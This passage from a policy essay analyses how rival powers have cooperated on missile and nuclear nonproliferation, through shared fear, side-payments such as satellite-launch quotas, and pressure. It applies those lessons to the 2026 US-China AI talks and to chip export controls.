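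The MTCR is only a cartel of suppliers. Its members promise one another restraint, but they offer buyers little in return for going without missiles and no assurance that the buyers' neighbours will go without them too. If Coe and Vaynman are right, suppliers should find missiles harder to contain than nuclear weapons, even when the suppliers agree among themselves.

### American and Soviet cooperation in practice

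The drafting of the nuclear treaty fits the theory well. The American and Soviet delegates co-chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, and in August 1967 they submitted separate but identical drafts. The main obstacle until then had been an American plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, which West Germans would have helped to operate. The Soviet Union feared a nuclear West Germany above all and would not accept a treaty that allowed such a fleet. The United States let the plan lapse. Each superpower then used bribes and threats to get some of its client states to sign.

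The two superpowers also cooperated on particular cases. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed the report, Western governments pressed South Africa not to test, and no test took place. South Africa was not a Soviet ally, so the Soviet Union lost nothing by reporting it, but it did have to trust its main enemy to act on the information.

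China frightened both superpowers, but at different times, and they failed to cooperate against it. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about joint action to stop China from getting the bomb. Khrushchev was not interested. Six years later a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. The United States, which was beginning to see China as a possible counterweight to Moscow, gave no encouragement.

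The closest nuclear parallel to the MTCR is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew out of secret meetings that began in London in 1975. In May 1974 India had exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suppliers had no common conditions for their sales. Seven governments began the meetings: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They agreed to export listed items only under international inspection and to show restraint in selling technologies that can produce bomb material. They published their guidelines in 1978.

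In these talks, a supplier's fear of the buyer mattered more than its side in the Cold War. The Soviet Union was often closer to the American position than America's allies were. It favoured requiring buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. France and West Germany, which were both pursuing large sales, opposed this. In June 1975, while the London talks were still going on, West Germany signed a contract with Brazil that included enrichment and reprocessing, the two most sensitive technologies. France had no obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did not join until 1992.

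The Soviet Union was also at the London meetings from the start, so it could shape the rules before anyone asked it to follow them. China had no such chance with missile controls, as a Chinese embassy spokesman noted in 2000 when he said there was no rush to join a regime that others had drawn up.

### What the data show and what historians dispute

Coe and Vaynman also tested the theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the nuclear treaty or comply with it. They found that the reactions supported their predictions and concluded, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

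Such data help distinguish collusion from ordinary rivalry, because a superpower that was only competing would punish the other's friends and excuse its own. But they do not establish why the superpowers wanted the same thing. The Italian historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in the forum edited by Maddux and Labrosse, thinks that Coe and Vaynman make too much of France's quarrel with NATO and the Sino-Soviet split in explaining this. He gives more weight to Soviet worry about West Germany and to the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, which were approaching equality with those of the United States by the late 1960s. In his account, since each could now destroy the other, both had to accept the existing order in Europe and find a way to stabilise it.

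Coe and Vaynman's account implies that later rivals will cooperate once each has suffered from the spread of a technology among its own friends. Nuti's implies that they must first reach a rough balance with each other, so a rival that is still trying to catch up may refuse. Nuti's account fits the timing of the treaty, but it explains less well why the superpowers kept working together against countries such as South Africa, which had no bearing on the order in Europe.

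Other reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald question how firmly the United States held to nonproliferation. Elisabeth Roehrlich thinks scholars sometimes overstate the consistency of American policy. Brands gives the example of Pakistan, whose nuclear programme Washington opposed until it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. In January 1980 Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The United States thus told China that Pakistan's bomb was a secondary concern a decade before asking China to stop selling missiles to Pakistan.

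Nuti argues that when nonproliferation conflicted with a larger strategic aim, both the White House and the Kremlin chose the larger aim. Shared fear is therefore a weaker basis for cooperation than the treaty's success suggests, because it sustains cooperation only while neither rival has a pressing use for the third party.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that only two countries can supply a technology and each gains 5 if it exports to a certain third party. Each also suffers harm if the third party gets the technology, whoever supplied it, but a second shipment does no further harm. The harm is 7 for a supplier that fears the third party and 2 for one that does not.

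| What the two suppliers do | Result for a supplier that suffers 7 | Result for a supplier that suffers 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither exports | 0 | 0 |
| It exports, the other does not | −2 | 3 |
| It holds back, the other exports | −7 | −2 |
| Both export | −2 | 3 |

The supplier that suffers 7 does better by holding back if the other supplier holds back, since 0 is better than −2. If the other exports, the harm is already done, so it does better by exporting too and gaining the 5. Two such suppliers can therefore end up with neither exporting or with both exporting. Both prefer that neither exports, but each must be confident that the other will hold back.

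Let p be the chance that the other supplier holds back. Holding back then brings −7 × (1 − p) on average, while exporting brings −2 whatever the other supplier does. Holding back is better only if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. In general, p must be greater than the gain from exporting divided by the harm. The more harm a supplier fears, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will hold back, but even a supplier that fears the buyer will sell if it thinks its rival is probably selling.

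A supplier whose harm is only 2 will export whatever the other does. Exporting leaves it better off by 3 if the other holds back and by 5 if the other exports, so trust makes no difference to its choice. If both suppliers are like this, each gets 3 when both export and 0 when neither does, so they have no reason to want an agreement.

The difficult case is a pair of suppliers in which one suffers a harm of 7 and the other a harm of 2. The second supplier exports, so the first can either hold back and end with −7 or export as well and end with −2. The first cannot get the outcome it wants by promising restraint or proving that it kept its promise. The second supplier needs a reason other than shared fear to stop exporting.

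### Did China fear the missiles it sold?

Missile exports in the early 1990s seem to fit this last case, with the United States as the supplier that feared the buyers. Missiles in the Middle East could reach American troops, and on 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud killed 28 of them in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Four months later the United States imposed its first missile sanctions on Chinese companies.

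China had much less to worry about. The DF-3 missiles it sold to Saudi Arabia could not reach China, whose western border is roughly 3,000 km from Riyadh. China had no troops in the region except those helping the Saudis run the missiles, and it did not open a military base abroad until 2017. Pakistan is China's neighbour, but it was also a long-standing partner, and its missiles were meant for India. China had fought a border war with India in 1962, and a stronger Pakistan gave India another front to defend, so Pakistan's M-11s may have made China safer on balance.

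In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig examined why states helped others acquire nuclear weapons. He compared cases of sensitive nuclear assistance from the second half of the twentieth century, including China's help to Pakistan in the 1980s. He found that strategic circumstances explained the pattern better than the supplier's need for money. States tended to help the enemies of their enemies. They were less likely to help a country they were strong enough to attack, since a nuclear weapon there would limit their own freedom of action. They were more likely to help if they did not depend on a superpower that could punish them for it.

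Kroenig argues that the spread of a weapon threatens strong states unequally. It does the most harm to the state that can send forces anywhere, because more places become dangerous for those forces. A rival with a shorter reach loses little, and it may gain if the powerful state has to be more careful. So in the 1990s the United States was asking China to help preserve an American advantage.

The theory concerns governments' decisions about nuclear assistance, and it only partly explains China's missile exports. It explains sales such as the DF-3 and the M-11 better than the later trade in parts and materials, much of which private firms carried on for profit. It also doesn't explain why China largely stopped selling complete missiles even though neither Pakistan nor Saudi Arabia had become more threatening to it.

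North Korea is a better test of whether fear is enough, because China has its own reason to worry about North Korean missiles. They gave the United States a reason to put a missile defence system in South Korea in 2017, and China regarded the system's radar as a threat to its own forces. China has voted for UN sanctions on North Korea since 2006, but American reports have continued to name Chinese firms and individuals as suppliers to North Korea's missile programme. Either China's fear was too weak to make it enforce its rules against its own traders, or it feared a collapse in North Korea more than it feared the missiles.

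The case of Iran suggests that a rival may fear the same third party but only some of its capabilities. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Donald Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, said the United States and China both wanted to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. That same year, the State Department called entities in China the primary source of a range of goods for Iran's ballistic missiles. The two positions are compatible if China worries much more about an Iranian nuclear warhead than about the missile that might carry it. A government that wants a rival's help must therefore find out which capability the rival fears, as well as which country.

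### Why AI could be different

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to see a common interest in keeping advanced AI from terrorists, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They warn that capable models could help terrorists make biological weapons or attack power grids and water systems. They want governments to track advanced chips and guard model weights, somewhat as they control the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

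They do not expect the rivals to stop competing. Their strategy also relies on deterrence, with each state threatening to sabotage the other's attempt to gain a decisive lead in AI. The superpowers similarly deterred each other during the Cold War while working together to deny the bomb to others.

The argument is most persuasive for biological weapons and non-state groups, where Kroenig's reasoning has little force. An epidemic that starts in one country can reach the other, so a rival cannot count on the weapon hurting only its enemy. A small group may also be impossible to deter, because it has no territory to lose. Both countries would therefore be harmed by the spread of what they supply 7.

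Chinese authorities have described this danger too. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that misuse of AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Six months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists had met in Beijing and called for red lines for AI, including that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The signatories included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They could not commit their governments, but their statement is evidence that experts on both sides can agree on a specific danger.

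Cyberattacks are less clearly a shared danger. Criminals with a capable model can attack Chinese hospitals as well as American ones, but a government may tolerate hackers who mostly attack its rival. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent treated the models' Chinese origin as part of the problem, which is a reason to compete with China rather than work with it.

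Agreement is even harder when the third party is a state. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. If Washington asked China to withhold a model from one of these partners, the request would resemble the one about missile exports to Pakistan.

Two fearful rivals can keep a technology from a third party only if nobody else supplies it. In 1975 seven governments covered most of the nuclear market, and even then France and West Germany resisted the American and Soviet positions. France again has an independent supplier, the Paris company Mistral, which has published the weights of many of its AI models. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, the United States and China would have to work together to persuade or coerce such countries, and most of those countries would have to agree willingly.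 Nobody has yet offered them a bargain comparable to the one in the nuclear treaty.

### The talks of 2026

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, the meeting helped to move AI issues into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue, but the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

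By July the two governments were planning talks on AI, which were expected to cover the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. Asia Times found that Chinese state media and commentators doubted America's motives and said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Such doubts are a problem for the fear view in general. A rival warned about third parties has to decide whether the warning is sincere or an attempt to slow it down.

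In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that chip export controls were not part of the talks and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Diplomats from the two countries had already met officially to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

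Xi then made a state visit to Washington. At the end of it, the two governments announced that they had agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side, and they are nearly identical. However, the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November 2026". The White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement uses "AI".

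The agreement was looser than Bessent's proposal, because a channel lets a government report an incident but a notification system would require it to. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

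In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The exchange on testing comes closer to supplier-side restraint than anything else under discussion, since a developer that finds a dangerous ability before release can still decide who gets the model. But Bessent was describing an American expectation, and sharing test methods would not commit either side to act on the results.

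Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent was more specific the next day, announcing that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

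China's public account was more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The report does not mention an agreement on military decisions. In October 1994, American officials also described a promise about missiles in more detail than Chinese officials did. The difference may mean less here, because a summary of a leaders' meeting leaves out a good deal.

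It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The talks were still due on 17 November, and neither Xinhua's report on Shenzhen nor the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried mentions a separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The published commitments cover what the two governments do with their own AI systems and what they tell each other when something goes wrong. None concerns the spread of AI to third parties. The Cold War offers a hopeful comparison, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But by 1963 each had already seen an ally defy it. The London meetings likewise followed India's nuclear test, and the MTCR's members turned their attention to terrorists only after September 2001. If the United States and China follow the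 same pattern, they will probably wait for a serious case of misuse before they restrict what they supply, and one of them may learn of it through the incident channel.

On 28 September a reporter asked whether China's dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, answered that China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The countries that an American-Chinese agreement might deny advanced AI would have seats at the United Nations.

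## The view that a rival must be paid

A supplier that does not fear the buyer may still stop selling if it can get something it wants more. Diplomats call this issue linkage, which means trading a concession on one matter, such as missile exports, for a concession on an unrelated one, such as satellite launches. The benefit offered in return for restraint is called a side-payment, though it is rarely cash. In the 1990s the United States offered China waived sanctions, satellite launches and access to nuclear technology. It offered Russia launches and space contracts.

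On this view, China broke its missile promises because the payments were too small, or because it had already received them.

### How large the payment must be

In the invented example, the rival gains 5 from exporting and suffers a harm of 2, so exporting leaves it better off by 3 when the other supplier does not export. The other supplier must therefore offer the rival more than 3 to stop, and must be able to take the payment away if the rival exports. If the other supplier pays everything at the start, the rival can keep the payment and still gain 3 by exporting.

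A payment just above 3 is enough only if the payer catches every breach and then stops paying. Let S be the payment and q the chance that the payer catches a breach. A supplier that keeps its promise gets S, and one that breaks it gets 3 + (1 − q) × S on average, so keeping the promise is better only if S is above 3/q. If the payer catches half of all breaches, it must offer more than 6.

A payer that would never sell the technology itself should pay up to 7 to prevent the sale, because it loses 7 if the third party gets the technology. With perfect detection, any payment between 3 and 7 leaves both sides better off. Once the chance of catching a breach falls to 3/7, about 43%, the necessary payment reaches 7 and the payer no longer gains from a deal.

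Most real rewards come in instalments, and a supplier tempted to cheat compares the immediate sale with the rewards still to come. A steady flow of business therefore gives it more reason to keep its promise than a single large reward does. The side offering the reward sacrifices least by choosing something it hardly needs but the rival values highly.

### Satellite launches as payment

China's satellite-launch business seemed to meet these conditions. It sold launches on Long March rockets to foreign customers, many of whom owned American-built satellites that needed an American export licence. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Congress also required a presidential waiver for each launch. Washington could therefore allow or stop the trade one satellite at a time.

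Diamond (1998), in *U.S. Renews Effort to Bring China into Missile Control Regime*, valued a launch at $40 million to $100 million. According to Zaborsky, a January 1995 agreement allowed China to launch up to 15 American-built satellites into geosynchronous orbit through 2001. At Diamond's prices, that quota was worth $600 million to $1.5 billion. The United States had negotiated the limit to protect its own launch companies from low Chinese prices, so it could pay China simply by raising it.

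The money also went to roughly the right place, because China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which ran the launches, was one of the two companies that the United States had sanctioned in 1991. Most of the other Chinese firms that the United States sanctioned over the years did no business with American partners, as Zaborsky points out, so they had little to gain from such a bargain or lose by breaking it.

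### The offer of March 1998

In late March 1998 two State Department officials, John Holum and Robert Einhorn, took a larger offer to Beijing. According to a leaked National Security Council memo, the offer required China to adopt effective export controls on missile technology, including controls on unlisted goods, and to stop exporting MTCR-listed items to any country outside the regime. China would also have to end all cooperation with Iran on ground-to-ground missiles, even those below the MTCR's limits.

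In return, the United States would support China's entry into the MTCR and sign an agreement on scientific cooperation in space. It would raise the launch quota and replace the separate waivers for each satellite with a blanket waiver. This would have made the launch business more dependable for China, but it would also have removed one of Washington's opportunities to withhold that business.

China refused. An American official explained to Diamond (1998), in *House Seeks to Limit Space Cooperation with China*, that China's missile trade still had political value and that China had long objected to suppliers' cartels. China also complained that the United States sold missiles and long-range fighter-bombers to countries it chose while asking China to stop similar sales, and neither this complaint nor the official's reasons concerned the price of a launch.

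Still, the offer was probably too small. China would have had to give up missile-related trade with most of the world, including Pakistan, and would mainly have gained more of a business it already had. If China valued the trade for political reasons, it may have wanted political concessions in return. In February 1999 an unnamed senior Chinese official told the Financial Times that an American missile defence system in East Asia would entitle China to stop following the MTCR's rules, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States was unwilling to give up missile defence or its arms sales to Taiwan in return for Chinese export controls.

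Within weeks, American politics made a better offer impossible. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket had crashed just after lift-off, destroying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted to know whether China had found the real cause, so Loral led a review by several satellite companies. The Chinese received the review's report before the State Department did. On 4 April 1998 *The New York Times* revealed that a classified Pentagon report had concluded that Loral and another satellite maker, Hughes, had helped China make its nuclear missiles more reliable. The companies denied violating their licences.

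In May the House of Representatives voted to ban commercial satellite exports to China, by 364 to 54 according to the Heritage Foundation's *Commercial Space Cooperation Should Not Harm National Security*. It also passed a non-binding resolution urging the administration not to use space cooperation as an incentive for China to change its export behaviour, so it was objecting to the incentive itself as well as to the leak.

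The ban did not become law, but Congress moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department back to the stricter State Department, effective March 1999. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded that Loral and Hughes had deliberately passed technical information to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Space Launch Vehicles* (2006), Loral agreed in 2002 to pay a $14 million fine, and Hughes and its new owner Boeing settled a year later for $32 million, part of it in credit for better export compliance.

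China's stated reasons for refusing the March offer had nothing to do with the backlash, so the backlash does not explain that refusal, but it did damage the next offer. When the United States resumed launch licensing in exchange for China's November 2000 promise, China had good reason to doubt that the business would last, and new sanctions stopped it within a year.

### Russia and the engines for India

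The United States had more success with Russia. In 1991 the Soviet space company Glavkosmos agreed to sell India rocket engines fuelled by liquid hydrogen, along with the technology and training to build more. India said it wanted the engines to launch satellites, but American officials were sceptical and thought the technology could also help India build long-range missiles. Press reports at the time valued the contract at about $350 million, although The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) puts it at $120 million.

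In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency, but Russia kept the contract. In June 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993), the Clinton administration warned of more sanctions but now also held out the prospect of "billions" in American contracts. In July, Russia agreed to freeze the sale and bring it within the MTCR's limits. It could still ship some engines, but not the know-how or equipment for making them. An American official thought the engines alone might fetch only $2 million or $3 million each, so Russia was giving up most of the contract's value.

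Payment followed quickly. On 2 September 1993 the two governments signed a memorandum on the MTCR, described in Pitts's *Agreements with Russia on MTCR, Space, Energy Discussed* (1993), and an agreement on satellite launches. The launch agreement, the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between the United States and Russia Regarding International Trade* (1993), let Russia launch eight commercial satellites into geosynchronous orbit by the end of 2000, in addition to one it had already been promised, but no more than two in any twelve months. If a Russian bid was more than 7.5% below the lowest Western bid, the two governments would hold special consultations.

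The United States also brought Russia into the International Space Station and pledged $400 million over four years to its space programme, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station* reported. By 1995 the total had grown to nearly $650 million in NASA purchases from Russia for the fiscal years 1994 to 1997, according to *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, a report published that year by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

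Scherr (1993), in *U.S., Russia Agree on MTCR Guidelines*, reports that Lynn Davis, who led the American negotiators, denied that the United States was compensating Russia for the lost contract. But Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian space agency, described the deal as compensation. According to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993), he told the Russian parliament that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, against $350 million from India. Koptev was defending an unpopular decision and had reason to choose a high figure, but eight launches at the prices Diamond gives for China would have earned between $320 million and $800 million.

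Many members of the Russian parliament were angry all the same. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*, one group accused the country's leaders of trading Russia's interests for American political support, and parliament decided to review Russia's promise to follow the MTCR. Russia did not withdraw the promise, and it became a member in 1995.

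Russia largely kept its word on India. It agreed to sell seven engines without the technology, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. But Indian scientists said they had already received drawings of the engine, and Davis acknowledged that some information had passed before the freeze. India did not successfully fly its own engine of this type until 2014, so the bargain probably delayed India by many years, though the difficulty of the technology also played a part.

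The launch quota did not stop Russian organisations from helping other buyers. In 1998 and 1999 the United States sanctioned ten of these organisations, most of them for helping Iran's missile programme. By then it had agreed to raise the quota to 16 launches, and it refused to go higher until Russia acted on Iran. In July 1999, after Russia had passed an export control law with criminal penalties, Washington raised the quota to 20. This was a cautious increase, made while most of Russia's promises were still unproven.

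*Has the Russian Space Launch Quota Achieved Its Purpose?* (U.S. Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 1999) records a debate about this policy. Holum called the quota the single most effective way to influence the Russian government. Wilbur Trafton, who ran Lockheed Martin's launch business, said that about $1.5 billion had already gone to Russia through a joint venture with two Russian companies. Nobody had accused either company of helping Iran, and Trafton thought it unfair to use their business as leverage. Holum replied that rewarding only the companies that behaved well would leave others free to trade with Iran, whereas a limit on the whole industry gave the Russian government a reason to police it.

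The United States abolished the quota in December 2000, a month before it was due to expire. Washington still had to license each satellite, but it could no longer offer Russia a higher limit, and disputes over Russian missile exports continued.

Russia was easier to compensate than China for giving up a sale. It was short of money and wanted the Indian contract mainly for the income, so income from elsewhere was a good substitute. China's missile sales to Pakistan also weakened India, a benefit that satellite launches could not replace.

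### China, Iran and the nuclear agreement

China did accept an inducement in the nuclear field. The United States and China signed an agreement on civilian nuclear trade in July 1985, but Congress blocked it until the President certified that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. Neither Ronald Reagan nor George H. W. Bush did so, and Congress added conditions after the Tiananmen killings. By 1997, according to *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt, 2007), American companies were lobbying to bid in a Chinese market worth as much as $50 billion. China wanted American reactor technology for its expansion of nuclear power.

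The two governments had negotiated since early 1995 and reached a deal on 29 October 1997, the day President Jiang Zemin met Clinton at the White House. China promised in writing to begin no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. It would finish only two existing projects, a very small research reactor and a plant to make metal casing for nuclear fuel. China insisted on keeping the document secret, and American officials said they could not otherwise have got a written pledge that named Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Following Summit, Clinton Looks To Activate Sino-U.S. Nuclear Accord*.

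China made a real sacrifice by giving up nuclear sales to Iran that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed. Iran belonged to the treaty and had a right to peaceful nuclear trade under inspection. Einhorn told Congress in February 1998 that China had suspended the sale of two power reactors to Iran and cancelled a uranium conversion plant (*Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China*). The plant could have supplied an essential part of a weapons programme. China had also issued nuclear export regulations and joined the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear suppliers that requires inspections on the items it lists.

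Clinton signed the certifications on 12 January 1998, and Congress then had 30 legislative days to object. In mid-January, American intelligence intercepted calls in which an Iranian nuclear official and a Chinese state company negotiated the sale of a chemical that Iran could use to prepare uranium for enrichment. They also discussed a cover story and false documents. When Washington protested in February, China pointed out that the chemical was not on the control lists of either group of nuclear suppliers, but it stopped the sale.

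Diamond read this as a sign of how much China valued the nuclear agreement. The timing supports that reading, because Congress was still reviewing the agreement and China could have lost all of it. The episode also shows that the bargain depended on US surveillance. A state company was negotiating with Iran less than three months after the promise, and Washington found out only because it had intercepted the calls.

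The agreement took effect on 18 March 1998, but it only made China eligible for American exports. Einhorn said that Washington could withhold new licences or revoke old ones if China broke its word, and officials at a White House (1997) briefing had promised to monitor the pledge closely. China received very little for years. The Energy Department held up 16 applications because the United States wanted a blanket assurance that China would not pass the technology on, while China offered assurances case by case. The large reward came in July 2007, when Westinghouse, by then controlled by Toshiba of Japan, signed a contract worth an estimated $8 billion to build four reactors in China and transfer the technology.

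China appears to have kept to the main terms on Iran. By 2007 the Iranian power reactor that Washington objected to was a Russian project, and the United States had not sanctioned China's main nuclear company for proliferation. But the promise about Iran did not stop China's nuclear trade with Pakistan, including the 2004 reactor contract.

Several differences help explain why China accepted this bargain and refused the missile offer five months later. The nuclear promise concerned one buyer and one technology, and China had less strategic use for Iranian reactors than for Pakistani missiles. The nuclear bargain would also open a trade that had been closed to China, whereas the missile offer would raise its quota in an existing one. Congress had written the main nuclear conditions into law, which fixed what China had to do in return. In 1998, Einhorn opposed adding missile exports to those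 conditions because that would have "amount[ed] to moving the goalposts".

### Objections to paying

Side-payments go to suppliers that have sales to stop, so a country that never sold missiles gets nothing. In November 2000 China obtained a waiver of sanctions for sales it had already made. At the 1999 hearing Senator Daniel Akaka quoted an editorial in *The Economist* on what North Korea's leader had apparently learned: "the worse he behaves, the more desperately outsiders will try to buy him off".

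The payer also cannot easily tell how much money a rival needs. A supplier that would hold back anyway because it fears the buyer has an incentive to hide that fear and ask for money. In the invented example, it would claim that the harm to itself was 2 when it was really 7. Paying one supplier may therefore make others less willing to hold back without payment.

There is less evidence that payments caused new sales. China kept helping Pakistan after receiving waivers, but it had strategic reasons to do so anyway, and none of the cases above shows a government making a sale so that it would be paid to stop. Russia comes closest to what critics fear, because the United States rewarded it for restraint towards India and then had to bargain with it again over Iran. But the later transfers came from many separate companies, and a weak government may have failed to control them.

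It is harder to answer the objection that a payment gives no further incentive once it has been made. Licences and quotas spread the payment over time, but the threat to withdraw them makes them worth less, and a supplier that cannot rely on future payments may prefer a sale it can make today. Trafton said that customers had become so worried about the Russian quota that one demanded the right to switch to another launcher without penalty. The joint venture had sold no new launches on the open market since October 1997.

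The payer can also become dependent on the exchange. Lockheed Martin had ordered 101 Russian RD-180 engines for its new rockets under a $1 billion contract, and Trafton warned that Russia might abandon that deal if the launch business failed. Walter Slocombe, a Pentagon official, thought the connection was less direct but agreed that the engine was important to American space policy. So by 1999 the United States could not have cut off all its space business with Russia without harming its own launch programme.

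Rivals also have reason to doubt that they will get what they are offered. According to Zaborsky, Brazil joined the MTCR hoping for better access to space technology, but the United States kept pressing it to limit its rocket programme. He thought China might be similarly disappointed if it joined. In 2004 China could hope for new satellite launches, a role in the space station and recognition as a market economy, which would have helped it against anti-dumping duties. American officials could discuss these benefits but could not promise that Congress would allow them.

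### What Washington could offer on AI

The most obvious thing to offer China in exchange for restraint on AI is access to advanced chips. China wants them, the United States licenses their export, and Chinese developers need a continuing supply because each generation is soon outdated. A bargain might let Chinese companies buy more chips as long as China withheld its most dangerous models from third parties that both countries had agreed on.

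Washington has already relaxed some chip controls without asking China for restraint in return. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department cleared the way for these sales by reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Its conditions included requirements on supplies for American customers, independent testing and military use. None required China to limit its own AI exports, which the United States could have sought in exchange for the chips.

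A rival may also not want what the payer offers. In 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, an earlier and weaker chip than the H200, while trying to build up China's own chip industry. As Chinese chips improve, the United States can get less from China in return for access to American ones.

The September 2026 talks on AI excluded chip controls and, according to Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, controls on chipmaking equipment. Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than anything else, according to Stanciuc. Leaving them out deprives Washington of its strongest inducement. But if chips were available in return for cooperation on AI safety, China might refuse even the measures it wanted for its own protection until it received chips.

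A larger problem is that chips would strengthen the rival in the field where the United States wants to stay ahead. Satellite launches seemed to do the United States little harm until the Loral affair persuaded Congress that they were improving Chinese missiles. With chips, the harm is clear from the start, because a Chinese company could use them to train more capable models, including models that China might later supply to others.

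In the invented example, the rival needs a payment worth just over 3 to itself, and the payer will give up at most 7. If the payer loses one unit for every unit the rival gains, any payment between those amounts would suit both. But if the payer loses 2.5 units for every unit the rival gains, because it cares a great deal about its lead, even the smallest adequate payment would make it lose just over 7.5. No bargain is then possible, and the payer does better to let the third party have the technology.

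Rented computing power would be a better inducement than chips in that it can be withdrawn. Washington cannot take back a chip once it has reached China, and its owner can use it for years, but a data centre in another country can cut off a Chinese customer the same day. The export rule of November 2026 restricts this kind of access by requiring licences, which Washington could offer as part of a deal. Rented chips would still help China train better models for as long as the arrangement lasted.

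Lower tariffs would do less to strengthen Chinese AI. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that when the same officials discussed AI and trade in New York, Greer said possible tariff cuts on "nonsensitive" goods might cover consumer and agricultural products, energy and medical devices. Neither government has publicly linked those cuts to AI exports. Tariffs are easy to restore if the other side breaks a promise, but American farmers and manufacturers would also have to live with the uncertainty, much as Lockheed's customers did.

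## The view that pressure works better than payment

A government can also threaten to penalize a rival for selling. After Chinese missile sales, the United States cut China off from satellites, computers and contracts. On this view, China limited its exports because it feared such losses, and resumed selling when the threat faded.

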